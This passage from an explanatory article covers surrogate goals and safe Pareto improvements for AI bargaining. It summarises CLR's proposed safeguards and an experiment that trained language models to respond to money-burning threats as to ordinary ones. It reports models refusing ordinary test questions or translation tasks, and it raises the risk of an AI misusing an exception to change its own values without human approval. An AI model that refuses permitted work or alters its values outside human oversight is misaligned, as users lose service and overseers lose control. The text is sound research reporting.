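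Suppose they now agree that a clash will leave each of them with 40, the same as giving in. Locking in then gives an agent 60 if the other is flexible and 40 if the other has also locked in. Staying flexible gives 50 and 40 in the same two cases. Each agent therefore has a reason to lock in every time, and both end up with 40. The agreement makes each clash less harmful, but it leaves both agents worse off because they clash much more often.

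Aliceland and Bobbesia would be luckier, because if both appointed commissions that always claimed the desert, each would get 1, still more than their original average of 0.75. But if the agreement then fell through, the same commissions would lead them into war.

Bob faces a similar temptation with his surrogate goal. When Alice threatens the animals, refusing costs him $60 more than conceding. When she threatens to burn money, refusing saves him $40. He might therefore start conceding to threats to burn money only half the time, which would cut his average loss to $20 and Alice's average gain to $15. If he would still concede to threats against the animals 70 per cent of the time, she would do better to threaten them instead. If he became less willing to concede to both kinds of threat, he would suffer more from threateners who ignored his surrogate goal.

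CLR proposes two possible safeguards. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. The agents who always lock in satisfy the first, because each makes its demand whatever the other does, but they violate the second, because without the agreement they would lock in only one time in five. In this example, only foreknowledge independence prevents the drop from 48 to 40. CLR hasn't settled whether that safeguard is necessary in general.

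Foreknowledge independence may be hard to achieve in practice. Oesterheld worries that someone who planned to give an AI surrogate goals in twenty years might make many decisions differently in the meantime. One response is to adopt the surrogate goal first and leave all later bargaining decisions to an agent that really has it. Such an agent would not want to provoke threats against the surrogate goal, because it would mind if someone carried them out.

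### Why settle for this improvement?

A safe Pareto improvement may be better than the default without being the best strategy available. If Bob could convince Alice that he would never give in, she might leave him alone, and he would lose nothing instead of $28. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals. Proving that a strategy improves on the default doesn't show why agents should choose it over every other strategy they could commit to.

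CLR thinks one way to close the gap is to find changes that improve on any set of strategies the agents might have chosen, as DiGiovanni and his colleagues try to do. Another is for Bob to adopt a surrogate goal now and decide later whether to refuse all threats. Baumann gives a good reason for this order. Threateners might punish Bob for committing to refuse, but if he already has a surrogate goal, they can target that instead of the animals.

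Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider cases in which only one player can make detailed commitments. They argue that this player may still have reason to consider the other's interests, because the other may already have committed to resisting tricks that clearly leave it worse off, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. Alice has much less reason to resist a change that leaves her gains intact than one that takes them away.

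### Keeping the option open

CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks that the systems or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. But the AI would have to judge correctly that a new goal was only a surrogate, and a badly designed AI might misuse the exception.

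CLR's 2026 research agenda includes tests for whether AI systems recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. CLR also plans a list of warning signs for developers and a benchmark to measure which parts of this research AI systems can do. So far, it has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts, even when given plenty of background material. CLR warns that trying to prevent hasty commitments could also delay commitments that would have made safe Pareto improvements possible.

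Single combat may be a historical precedent for replacing a destructive conflict with a less destructive one, though CLR, which mentions the example, cautions that there are important differences. Two armies that agree to let their champions fight avoid a battle, but the losing army still has to honour the result.

### Teaching language models to dread burning money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports the first experiments on surrogate goals. Oesterheld and four colleagues tried to get language models to respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats.

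The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner, David, to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener promises to do something irrelevant, such as spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

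The models could only give in or refuse. The team sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in. In early tests, some models never gave in, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The team rewrote the instructions to get more varied responses and to discourage models from giving in to pointless threats. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well models can copy a given response than of how they would naturally respond to threats.

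The team compared four methods:

- **Prompting** gave the model an explanation of surrogate goals and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model to answer money-burning threats with responses that matched its usual behaviour towards ordinary ones.
- **The three-step method** asked the model to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary threat and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model never saw the original threat when it decided whether to give in.
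- **The three-step method with a trained translator** used a model fine-tuned to do the second step.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. Those responses still matter because a threatener may not know about the surrogate goal, or may ignore it.

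To check for interference, the team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent someone from burning money when nobody had made a threat. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by slightly more than 5 points when models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9.

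The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. The similarly capable GPT-4 showed no such decline, but prompting did make it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

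The team fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper came out. It is therefore unclear whether fine-tuning would work as well on newer models, which might infer that refusing a money-burning threat does their user no harm. The team raised a similar concern about models that can see the surrogate threat when they respond. GPT-3.5 also often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. This prevented a proper comparison of the two best methods on the same model.

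The experiments included no threatener, so they can't show whether one would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could also only give in or refuse, which left out other responses. A business facing a negative advertising campaign might run positive advertisements, for example, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The team suggests measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones, which would test more directly whether the method preserves each side's bargaining position.

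### Threats to something that many people value

One way surrogate goals suit moral threats well is that if Alice threatens to burn money instead of hurting the animals, Bob can refuse without endangering them.

Surrogate goals also leave room for honest trade. The farmer keeps his animals in cramped cages because it saves him money, so he has no reason to open the cages and threaten to burn money instead. Bob can still pay him to open them. Alice never wanted to hurt animals, so she is happy to switch to threatening to burn money, which works just as well. Bob doesn't have to refuse every proposal that might be a threat, as he would if he relied on a reputation for never giving in.

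But a threatener who wants the harm itself won't switch, because burning money wouldn't achieve that. Some kidnappers want revenge or publicity as well as ransom, and Lukashenko may have wanted disorder in the EU more than an end to sanctions.

Baumann suggests that an agent could choose a surrogate goal whose violation would be good. Bob's agent might treat a $10 gift to an animal sanctuary as a disaster, so that Alice would threaten to make one. If the agent refused her demand and she carried out the threat, she would help the animals. Baumann thinks this version is especially fragile. It would also bring back the problem of counterfactual trust, because many people give to sanctuaries for their own reasons, and somebody who had already planned a gift could ask Bob's agent to pay them to cancel it. Hardly anyone plans to burn money, so a surrogate goal of preventing that carries much less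 of this risk.

The greatest difficulty is that many people may care about the same animals. Baumann discusses a similar case in which a whole family wants to keep one member alive. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener may still prefer the original threat because it pressures all of them at once.

Suppose ten people like Bob decide together how to respond to threats, and Alice demands $40 from each. They concede 70 per cent of the time. By threatening the animals once, at a cost of $10 if they refuse, she gains an average of

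0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 10 = 277

If each of the ten had a different surrogate goal, she would have to threaten them separately and would gain only $25 from each, or $250 in total. She would still threaten the animals, because that would gain her $277. If all ten responded to a threat of the same $10 fire as they would to a threat against the animals, she would gain $277 from either threat, and she would switch if the fire were slightly cheaper.

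But each of the ten has a reason to leave adopting the shared goal to the others. A person who didn't adopt it would owe nothing when Alice threatened to burn money, but would still benefit if the animals were safer. If one person stayed out, the other nine would have to concede about 78 per cent of the time to make the harmless threat as profitable as the original. If three stayed out, the other seven would have to concede 99 per cent of the time. If four stayed out, the harmless threat would be less profitable than the original even if the other six always conceded.

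A surrogate goal that is too widely shared causes a different problem. If people who cared about animals and people who cared about ancient forests both dreaded the same fire, each group could lose money to threats that would otherwise have targeted only the other. Baumann suggests that people with the same concern should share a surrogate goal, and people with similar concerns should have similar ones. He doesn't know how agents could coordinate on this, especially if they can't communicate. Some might choose an unusual surrogate goal to attract fewer threats, while others might choose a popular one if the people who shared it were powerful enough to ban threats against it.
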